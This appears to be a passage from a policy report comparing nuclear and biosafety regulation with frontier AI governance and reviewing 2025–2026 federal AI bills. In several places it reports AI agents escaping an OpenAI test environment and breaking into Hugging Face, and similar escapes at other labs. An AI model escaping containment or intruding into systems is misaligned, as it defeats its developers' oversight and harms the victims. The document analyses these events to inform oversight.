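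| Who decided | The White House and NIH | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What resumed | Ten projects by exemption; others could seek review from December 2017 | Both kinds of training | The training tasks, apparently; the outside tests are unclear | Some training, apparently, by November |
| Outside check | NIH controlled the grants and received progress reports | None announced | None announced | None announced |

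The entry for November rests on OpenAI's description that month of models training without live internet access, which suggests that some training had restarted.

The companies acted much faster than the government had. OpenAI stopped training within weeks of discovering the Hugging Face intrusion, whereas the government paused funding three years after the ferret experiments. The companies' pauses also interrupted work worth far more money than the 21 virology projects. But the government used its pause to commission a long study of risks and benefits and hold public meetings, and kept it in place until it had a new rule. OpenAI said only that it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which it would assess itself.

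An outsider could check a training pause fairly easily. A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so an inspector with access to the machines' records could see whether it had stopped. The inspector would also need to see what the chips were doing, since the company might be using them to serve customers. It would have been harder in 2014 to prove that a virologist had not opened a freezer. METR's evaluators could perhaps check a pause at Anthropic now, but they only got desks there in October.

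The flu researchers' halt of 2012 is a closer parallel to the companies' pauses because the scientists imposed it on themselves. They planned to stop for 60 days but stopped for a year. When they announced the end of the halt in January 2013, they said work should not restart in countries that had not yet decided on conditions for it, including the United States. American laboratories, and foreign ones with American funding, were to wait for the government's decision. OpenAI and Anthropic could likewise have promised to let an outside evaluator decide when to restart, since there was no federal regulator to ask.

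## The six regimes compared, and where AI differs

For the six American regimes, the six questions about triggers, decisions, inspections, sanctions, money and failure have these answers:

| Regime | Trigger | Who decides | Who inspects | Sanction | Who pays | A notable failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), 1946–54 | Producing or holding fissionable material | The commission | The commission's own employees | Loss of material or contract; prison or death for passing on secrets | Taxpayers | A deliberate radioactive release stayed secret for 37 years |
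| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Building or running a civilian reactor | The NRC | Federal inspectors based at the plant | Fines, shutdown, loss of licence | Mostly the operators, through fees | Davis-Besse ran with a badly corroded lid |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Running a reactor as a member company | INPO, with pressure from other chief executives | INPO staff and engineers from other companies | Poor grades, higher insurance premiums | Member companies | Peach Bottom's executives resisted for three years |
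| NIH Guidelines | Taking NIH money for recombinant or synthetic DNA research | A committee at the institution, or NIH for the riskiest work | The committee and a safety officer | Loss of grants | The institution | Some committees seldom or never met |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Possessing a listed pathogen or toxin | CDC or the Department of Agriculture | The same two agencies | Fines, suspension, prison | Taxpayers, with laboratories paying to comply | An Army site shipped live anthrax for over a decade |
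| Gain-of-function policy, 2026 | Federal money for work that might make a pathogen more dangerous | The funding agency, on a federal body's advice | The institution, with some federal audits | Up to five years without federal life sciences funding | Taxpayers and institutions | The 2017 framework before it examined three projects in five years |

Most of these regimes followed an accident or a scare. The NRC is a partial exception, as Congress created it mainly because people had stopped trusting the AEC. The kind of scare seems to have affected how far the rules reached. Fears about recombinant DNA and laboratory-made bird flu, neither of which had hurt anybody, led to conditions on research money. Congress did not make private laboratories declare the pathogens they held until after the anthrax letters had killed five people.

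A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* (cited here from the Russian version on the Azerbaijani news site Minval) argues from this kind of history that the recent escapes from test environments at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are too remote from most people's lives to create lasting pressure for oversight. The recombinant DNA rules have lasted fifty years though no disaster prompted them, but NIH could make compliance a condition of its grants.

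Governments separated promotion from regulation late or not at all. One agency both promoted and regulated civilian reactors for twenty years. NIH still funds the research it regulates, CDC and the Department of Agriculture run laboratories of the kind they inspect, and the agencies that pay for gain-of-function research make the final decisions about it. The same could easily happen with AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, is part of the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business.

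Private holders were often regulated last, and two of the three biological regimes still do not bind a company that takes no federal money. Civilian reactors are the opposite case. Companies needed a licence from the day the law allowed them into the field, while the government's own weapons sites escaped outside regulation. A government probably starts by using whatever power it already has. It funded universities through grants and owned the weapons sites, but it has little funding power or ownership over frontier AI developers.

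### Counting plutonium and counting chips

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. Its inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough that a country might be able to make one bomb. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, and the IAEA's figure allows for some waste in manufacture.

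Inspectors keep track of plutonium through material accounting, which resembles a shop's stocktake. For each period they calculate:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 800 and ships 790. It should have 110 left. If inspectors find 107, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for, which is less than half a significant quantity.

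Measurement errors grow with the size of the plant, though. A plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel may handle 8,000 kilograms a year, so a 1 percent error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. In 2003 Japan announced that its Tokai plant was 206 kilograms short after 25 years of operation, and later recalculation reduced the gap to 59 kilograms. Inspectors therefore rely on seals and cameras as well. Accounting also covers only what a country declares. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA was regularly checking its declared material.

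In some ways chips are easier to track, because they are separate objects with serial numbers and an inspector can count them exactly. Haydn Belfield, who now works at Google DeepMind, bases much of his case for nuclear-style controls on this in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He writes that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive nuclear goods under international export rules has six to 59 manufacturers. He proposes a chip registry, random audits and usage reports from data centres. An auditor could also send cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for an undeclared training run, and the auditor would not need to see what it was computing.

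Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the comparison. They point to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, and they expect Chinese companies to make comparable chips eventually. Smuggled chips would be a problem for any registry, as Iraq's undeclared programme was for the IAEA.

A number of chips also tells an inspector less than a weight of plutonium does, because what matters is how much the chips compute over time. President Biden's 2023 order set its main reporting threshold for training runs at 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of that period, manages very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so a run of that length would need:

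10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips

A company willing to wait a year could manage with about 8,000 chips. In this respect, chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than the uranium itself. An inspector has to know how long the chips ran and what they were used for.

The larger problem is that training becomes more efficient. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in computing, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, the computing power needed after t months would be:

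C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/8)

After two years, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take an eighth as many. A company could then train it in 90 days on about 4,000 chips and stay well below the threshold, though the model would be just as dangerous. Better bomb designs also need less plutonium, and some American critics argued in the 1990s that the IAEA should treat 1 kilogram as significant. But physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, while nobody knows the minimum amount of computation needed to train a dangerous AI model.

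Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. This makes sense if the aim is to watch the biggest developers. A regulator worried about one ability, such as helping a beginner grow a pathogen, would have to keep lowering the threshold, and within several years it would be inspecting universities. A single threshold therefore cannot serve both aims. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less attractive if large efficiency gains reduced the need for computing power.

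A compute threshold is still useful for the largest training runs. Leading developers benefit from the same efficiency gains as everyone else, so new abilities usually appear first in their models. A regulator that tested those models would get some warning before smaller companies could match them.

### Copying

Plutonium cannot be copied, so a country that wants another 8 kilograms has to make it in a reactor and extract it from the used fuel. Pathogens copy themselves, and a bacterium that divides every half hour can have about 17 million descendants after 12 hours, but a thief still needs a living sample and the skill to keep it alive. A model's weights are a file that can be copied exactly.

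Controls on chips do little once someone has stolen a model's weights. One terabyte of weights fits in the memory of 13 H100s, so two ordinary servers with eight chips each could run a model that took 32,000 chips to train. The thief could not run thousands of agents on two servers, so a shortage of chips would limit the harm he could do, but he could still ask the model for advice. Hatz, whose review covers several papers on controlling computing power, notes that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear equivalent.

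In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) contrasts the military's custody of nuclear weapons with an AI business that depends on getting its products to as many people as possible. The contrast is strongest for developers that publish their models' weights. Others sell access to a model but keep the weights, so they still have something to guard. However, according to Belfield, as of September 2024 no company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

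Stealing a model is more like stealing a pathogen than stealing plutonium, because the thief can take a copy and leave the inventory complete.

### Knowing the danger in advance

Physicists can calculate what a given mass of plutonium will do. Doctors know what plague does because people have caught it, but nobody knew what the altered mousepox virus would do until it killed the mice. AI is closer to the mousepox case, which is why Belfield settles for computing power as a proxy for dangerous abilities.

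A model can also become more capable after its safety test, as users connect it to new tools and developers train it further. Its developer therefore has to keep reassessing it. A laboratory does not have to do this for a sample of plague in a freezer, which will be about as dangerous next year as it is now.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. This is a good argument against a treaty that divides countries into those with AI and those without it, but a much weaker one against domestic rules, which often deal with gradual hazards, as biosafety levels and the NRC's colour codes do.

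Their statement that AI is "not a weapon at all" also looks less reassuring than it did in June 2025. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had found their own way out of OpenAI's test environment. Gibbons concludes from this case that controlling nuclear weapons looks much easier than controlling advanced AI. A pathogen can escape through a torn glove, but it cannot search for a way out. None of the six regimes had to contain something that could, so an AI regulator would have to treat the model as a possible intruder as well as something to protect from intruders.

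### Who built it first

The American government developed nuclear weapons, owned the nuclear industry, and then let companies enter on terms it set. Frontier AI developers started as private businesses, so the government would have to impose terms on companies that already have products, customers and investors. It would also have to hire many of its experts from those companies.

Gibbons objects to leaving the decisions with a few executives. A president can order a nuclear launch alone, but voters chose the president, Congress can impeach, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. The head of an AI company answers to investors. She notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in June for the government to have the power to stop the release of risky models. She is right that the executives have no public mandate, but the AEC had one and still hid the radioactive release at Hanford.

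State control also made it possible to propose international control. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended giving the dangerous parts of nuclear technology to an international authority, because inspectors alone could not stop countries from secretly using national programmes to build weapons. Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations that June. The authority would control uranium and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. No country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the plan failed.

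Studies in Hatz's review attribute the failure to Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. One adds that the Soviets saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and concludes that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. A president today would also have to take OpenAI's or Anthropic's models from the companies before offering them to an international authority, whereas President Truman could offer to hand over the bomb because his government owned it.

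The IAEA was a more modest achievement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. Belfield wants a similar bargain for AI, in which only countries with certified domestic regulation could import the most advanced chips. His proposed international agency would both spread the benefits of AI and police it. The AEC's history is a warning against combining those roles, though countries might not admit inspectors from an agency that offered them no benefits.

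The treaty's role in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons is disputed. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, and today there are nine. The *Foreign Affairs* essay, as Minval presents it, attributes much of the difference to causes other than the treaty. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under American pressure, and the cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to get it. An AI treaty would probably depend just as heavily on powerful countries being willing to enforce it.

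### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed this literature in 2025. Hatz searched Scopus, Web of Science, arXiv and the web for English-language articles, preprints and reports, using nuclear terms together with "artificial intelligence". She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear field, and she found more in their reference lists. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory closely enough, made no recommendations for AI, or argued only for extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI. The 43 that remained fall into four groups:

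- *Early nuclear history.* These works disagree about secrecy. One finds that the physicist Leo Szilard had at best limited success when he urged colleagues to keep fission research secret before the war. Another infers from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that rival AI teams would stay close behind a leader even if it had wartime security.
- *International strategy.* Most of these scholars do not regard AI competition as a whole as an arms race, because AI is not a single weapon. One model of a technology race suggests that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.
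- *International institutions.* An "IAEA for AI" is a popular idea, but most of the works that discuss it stress its limits. One study of arms control argues that checking an AI agreement could become about as manageable as checking a nuclear one if inspectors concentrated on chips.
- *Domestic safety regulation.* This is the newest group and the most optimistic. One recommendation is that developers decide in advance which events they must report. OpenAI's slow recognition of its own incidents in 2026 is a good argument for that.

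Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Researchers take concepts from nuclear history, learn from its failures, and cite its boldest proposals to show that governments once took such ideas seriously. This seems right, but her selection criteria favour the conclusion, because a paper arguing that nuclear history has nothing to teach AI policy would have been unlikely to meet them. The review also shows how researchers have used the analogy, but not that any policy based on it would work.

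Amodei has compared the most powerful models to nuclear material that someone could turn into weapons, according to Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian account of the *Foreign Affairs* essay. This is narrower and better than the usual comparison to a nuclear weapon, because enriched uranium has legitimate uses and its owners can keep it under licence. The comparison supports guarding the models and controlling who can use them. It is still imperfect, because a thief can copy a model and inspectors can't weigh one as they can uranium.

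Much of the disagreement is about which AI companies a regime needs to cover. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Klyman and Piliero describe AI development as spread over tens of firms and countries. They would put less effort into restricting it and more into building norms for responsible behaviour, drawing on lessons from cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons. Belfield thinks international rules could focus on five to ten of the biggest companies. Both descriptions are plausible, because few companies can train the most capable model at any given time but many more can match it later. Belfield's approach would therefore work best against dangers that appear first at the frontier and that society can prepare for before the technology spreads.

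Critics of the nuclear comparison may still want strong rules. Horowitz and Kahn prefer to build on existing standard-setting bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration, which has far more power over a new drug than any American regulator has over an AI model. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast on nuclear policy, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than agreeing on international frameworks. The United States also put domestic rules first for reactors, which it began licensing 16 years before the NPT took effect.

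### Which instruments carry over

Rules about how a laboratory operates transfer best to AI, because they do not depend on counting anything. An inspector based on site, a duty to report accidents immediately, and a regulator that can stop work and has no stake in the product would serve much the same purpose at an AI company as at a reactor.

Registration and licensing can be applied to AI, but computing power is a less reliable trigger than those used in biosecurity and nuclear governance. It is still good enough to identify the largest developers, provided that the regulator can add others when tests reveal a dangerous ability in a smaller model. Requiring approval for individual training runs is also practical. Belfield expects only a few companies to attempt a frontier run, and only once or twice a year, so a regulator could examine each one properly.

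Lists of prohibited models and numerical limits on the risk of catastrophe are less practical for AI than lists of dangerous abilities and required safeguards, because the first two need a stable measure of danger. But a regulator would have to revise the lists of abilities and safeguards far more often than the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revises its reactor rules.

Inventories and export controls work only until the weights get out. Horowitz and Kahn say that export controls give a country time before competitors catch up, and that it must then decide how to use that time. The same is true of guarding a model's weights. Secrecy from birth would be hard to maintain for training methods that people at several competing companies already know. Government ownership would put the weights in official custody but would not make them harder to copy.

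## Federal regulation of frontier developers: the bills and drafts of 2025 and 2026

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but since September 2025 its members, two frontier developers and several advocacy groups have produced bills and drafts. Most set a computing threshold and call for incident reports and some kind of outside inspection. They differ over what should happen when a test goes badly: some would let an official or a judge stop the model, and others would leave the decision to the company.

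### What state law already requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, called a frontier AI framework. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic danger. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

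According to Counsel Stack, the law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Federal drafts have copied this definition almost word for word.

New York's RAISE Act requires similar frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers would have to register from November and that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before the federal drafts of June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the three laws as one model with shared requirements.

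The companies write the frameworks themselves. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the state laws do not guarantee that a framework is good enough.

California's law would also have been of limited use in the Hugging Face case. It requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in hurt nobody. OpenAI might still have had to report the break-in under a separate provision on models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe.

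### Six federal proposals

These proposals cover most of the range:

- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in September of that year. The Department of Energy would test the most powerful models before they went on sale. Developers would have to hand over code, weights and training data on request, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview*. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* puts the fine for refusing at $1 million a day or more.
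- Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, that they had published in June. Private inspectors with a licence from the Commerce Department would examine the biggest developers, and the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model in an emergency.
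- OpenAI's blueprint, published on 2 June, would require the most capable models to go through tests at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block anything.
- Anthropic published a framework eight days later. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, compares Anthropic's plan to the testing of aircraft, since the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic has since shared a draft bill with members of Congress, which the law firm Baker Botts describes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).
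- Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter framework would require federal approval before the release of any high-risk system. Broadband Breakfast reports that companies would have to prove safety in isolated government test facilities and renew their charters every ten years.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would forbid the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

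| Proposal | Developers it covers | What the tests examine | Who tests | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Those above a computing threshold | Models, for dangerous behaviour | Energy Department | Nobody, if the developer cooperates with the tests |
| FRONTIER Act | Those above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger spenders | The company's safety plan and practices | Private verifiers with a federal licence | Secretary of Commerce |
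| OpenAI's blueprint | Makers of the most capable models | Models and their safeguards | CAISI | The company |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The largest developers | Models and the company's practices | The company and registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| Jayapal's framework | "AI companies", without a definition | High-risk systems | Government facilities | The approving authority, or a safety inspector after release |
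| Sanders–Casar bill | Developers of advanced AI | To be settled | A future agency | Congress, through the ban itself |

The FRONTIER Act sets developers' obligations by size. Any developer above the computing threshold must publish a report on each new model. A company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and taken in more than $50 million must also publish a safety plan and hire an auditor every year. Verifiers examine only companies that have spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion. Revenue is a poor guide to which companies need inspection, though a reasonable one to which can afford it. A company with rich investors and few customers would avoid examination by verifiers even if it had trained the most dangerous model in the country.

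The bill also lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the Commerce Department could not extend coverage to equally dangerous models that will fall below the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Yet the bill directs officials to consider such efficiency gains when they set the threshold. ARI recommends that the regulator adjust the threshold as it becomes less reliable and eventually define frontier models by what they can do.

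Sanders's bill already uses abilities as criteria for superintelligence, including speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without authorisation and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. The scope of the ban depends on whether the bill is read to require all of the criteria or only one. If one is enough, the ban would cover models that companies have today, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had already shown that they could get into secured systems without authorisation.

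### A dangerous model under three of the proposals

Suppose a large developer plans to release a model next month. Testers discover that it can guide a moderately skilled criminal through an attack on a regional electricity network. They put the chance of a successful attack within a year at 5 percent and the likely damage at $4 billion. (The numbers are invented.)

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would probably recommend stronger filters or a limited release. The company would have to publish the findings and explain its response, but it could release the model anyway. It could also release the model if CAISI ran out of time before finding the problem. OpenAI wants companies to remain liable for severe harm, which might make an executive hesitate. Khan points out that the blueprint states this as a single principle and leaves Congress to write a workable rule.

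The FRONTIER Act would give the government more to do:

1. A verifier who concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.
2. The Secretary gives the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time, and then issues a provisional order. It takes effect as soon as the company receives it.
3. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold one and decide. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
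4. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. If the hearing takes all the time allowed, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order.
5. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding. The company can now challenge it in the federal district court in Washington.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for ten years. The order can also cover modified versions of the model, as well as development and use inside the company. Covering internal use matters because the models in the 2026 incidents were running inside companies.

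However, the verifier might never make the referral. The duty to refer applies only when a company has failed to reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough precautions for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The expected damage here is 5 percent of $4 billion, or $200 million. If the verifier thought the model would bring its users $1 billion in benefits, it could call the risk acceptable and make no referral. The Secretary's power to issue an order does not depend on benefits, but the Secretary would have to learn of the danger from someone else. Congress could fix this by requiring verifiers to report every imminent catastrophic risk.

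In a statement on the bill, ARI criticises the same test because developers would be the first to apply it, when deciding whether to release a risky model. A company can easily persuade itself that its own product will do a lot of good.

Under Anthropic's draft, an outside evaluator would also have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Department. But the department could not order a halt itself and, according to Baker Botts, would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. It would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

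The electricity case might pass this test, since $4 billion is well over the limit, but the two sides would dispute whether a 5 percent chance is enough. The department's lawyers would say that a one in 20 chance of a disaster is plainly a risk, and the company's lawyers would say that the attack will probably never happen. The judge would have few precedents. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents the leading laboratories have disclosed caused damage or deaths on this scale. If the department waited for clearer evidence, the attack might happen first.

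Anthropic's draft is far from the aircraft comparison, in which a manufacturer has to satisfy the regulator before carrying passengers. The draft would require the government to persuade a judge before it could stop a model. Requiring a judge protects companies from a vindictive official, and federal judges can act within days when necessary. But the judge would be a generalist who has to understand the technical evidence and may never have seen a similar case.

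ARI's compromise seems better than either arrangement. A senior official's order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The model would stop while the danger was still in dispute, and the company would not have to wait up to 45 days for a chance to go before a judge.

### Whether CAISI could do the testing

CAISI now tests models only for companies that agree to testing. The June 2026 executive order asks developers for up to 30 days' access to models before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

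OpenAI's list of what CAISI needs before its tests could become mandatory includes a permanent basis in law, reliable funding, faster hiring at competitive pay, computers cleared for classified work, and experts and data from the national security agencies. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have given CAISI legal status and $300 million over three years. That is $100 million a year, about an eighth of what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to collect from the nuclear industry in 2026. CAISI would have far fewer companies to watch, but it would also compete for staff with some of the best-paying employers in the world.

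Khan's main criticism is that CAISI's tests would restrain companies only as far as CAISI could keep up with them. Suppose five companies each release six important models a year, and one team needs four weeks to test a model. Two teams could test 26 of these 30 models a year, and the other four would reach the public untested. Three teams would be enough on average, but not if several companies released models in the same fortnight. A company could also gain by being slow to hand over its model, unless the time limit for testing began only once CAISI had full access.

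The opposite rule, that nobody may release a model until the tests are finished, has an obvious drawback too, because the wait can be long. Some applications to the select agent programme waited five years.

Drug regulation offers a solution. In the United States, a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after filing its application unless the Food and Drug Administration puts the trial on hold. The deadline forces officials to work quickly, while the power to impose a hold still lets them act on an early warning. OpenAI's blueprint includes a deadline but doesn't give officials the power to impose a hold.

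More staff would not solve every problem. Khan argues that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. She thinks even the tests for cyber and biological dangers lack agreed methods. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the missing methods with the companies. That is probably the fastest approach, but it would let the companies help design the tests used on their own models.

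She also questions the plan to create a market of private assessors. She suggests that government teams could be quicker and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine. ARI agrees for now, and wants officials to carry out all the examinations until there are enough good private verifiers. Even then, officials would keep doing some examinations so that they could judge the private verifiers' work.

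The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the job to the Energy Department instead of CAISI, since the department's laboratories already have classified computers and weapons experts. AGORA's database entry on the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, says the programme would include classified testing. But Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) says the bill provides no new money. The department's record with the safety board for its own weapons sites is also a reason to limit it to testing and have another body enforce the rules.

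### The case against a licensing agency

Jayapal's framework comes closest to full licensing, since companies would need permission both to exist and to release high-risk systems. Opponents of a licensing agency worry about how far its authority would spread, who would influence it and what a president might do with it.

Chemical Facility Security News raises the concern about scope even for the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which requires only information and cooperation from companies. It predicts that a duty to hand over information, with heavy fines for refusing, would certainly become active regulation. This is plausible because the bill also requires the Energy Department to recommend a system of federal oversight to Congress every year. But Congress would have to pass that system, so the move to active regulation would at least be public.

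Jayapal's framework is more vulnerable to this objection because it does not define an AI company, so a hospital that builds its own diagnostic software might need a charter. Supporters of regulation can answer with narrow definitions and expiry dates. ARI's plan would cover only companies that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year, and it would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Khan calls the tests and audits a "tollbooth" for any start-up that tries to reach the frontier. They would add to a start-up's costs, but the amount is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

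Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, is harder to answer. Khan argues that an agency which keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the companies that know most about the technology. She would limit this influence by making the agency follow the usual federal rulemaking procedure, which includes publishing a draft, taking comments and giving reasons. The FRONTIER Act requires that procedure, but it also lets developers choose and hire their own verifiers, who would have good reason to keep their customers happy.

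Financial auditing has the same weakness. Enron's auditor approved the company's misleading accounts while earning large fees from it, and in 2002 Congress set up a board to inspect auditors. The FRONTIER Act would have Commerce license the verifiers, check their independence and revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turned out to be unsafe. It would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits, which removes one reason to be thorough. ARI proposes that the government eventually assign each developer a second verifier for each type of risk to repeat the first one's work, which would give the first less to gain from a lenient review.

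Concentrated power is the most serious worry. An official who can stop a model can also hurt a company that has annoyed the president or help one that has pleased him. Under the FRONTIER Act, that official would be the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can fire at will. Presidents do take a personal interest in such companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November Trump directly lobbied the board of the chipmaker Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive, and the board did.

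Jayapal's plan would give Congress the power over the largest companies, which may be worse. The country tried something similar with the Second Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered for 20 years in 1816. The charter's renewal became a central issue in the election of 1832, when President Andrew Jackson vetoed it. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the plan. She compared AI companies with banks, pharmaceutical firms and reactor owners, which cannot open until they satisfy conditions set in the public interest. She is right, but today an agency applies published criteria to each of them, and a bank does not need the Senate's approval to open.

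Supporters of regulation can also reply that a president can pressure companies even without a law. ARI claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. If so, the companies have no written order to challenge in court. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president could still cite some other reason, but a judge could examine whether it was the real one.

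These objections are good reasons to be wary of an agency that must approve every model under broad standards, but they are much weaker against a narrow power to stop a dangerous model for a few days, with written reasons that a judge can review. Giving that power to an independent commission like the NRC would be even safer than giving it to a cabinet secretary, but a commission would take longer to set up.

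### After the midterms

The elections of November 2026 gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats will need four Republican votes there. To override a veto, they would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted to override.

Trump could plausibly veto a strict bill. The White House's March 2026 legislative framework called for light regulation through existing agencies and for broadly overriding state AI laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). Trump has since encouraged the industry to regulate itself, including through the September accord. An analyst quoted by AP suggests that Democrats build on parts of the March framework they could support, such as protecting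 children and holding down electricity prices.

Several federal efforts have already failed because of preemption, the overriding of state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to add preemption to a defence bill also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The June 2026 draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws on how companies develop AI models. ARI's president, Brad Carson, complained that it turned a floor into a ceiling (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Democrats who lead a House commission on AI said the draft could not even serve as a basis for dialogue (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

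The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower, but it would not expire, as the June draft's would have. States could not impose their own rules on disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk, but they could still regulate how people use AI. Their attorneys general could also sue to enforce much of the federal law. Supporters such as Rep. Jay Obernolte's office want one national standard instead of a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI and Anthropic also want Congress to override state laws on these subjects, which would save them from having to comply with several at once.

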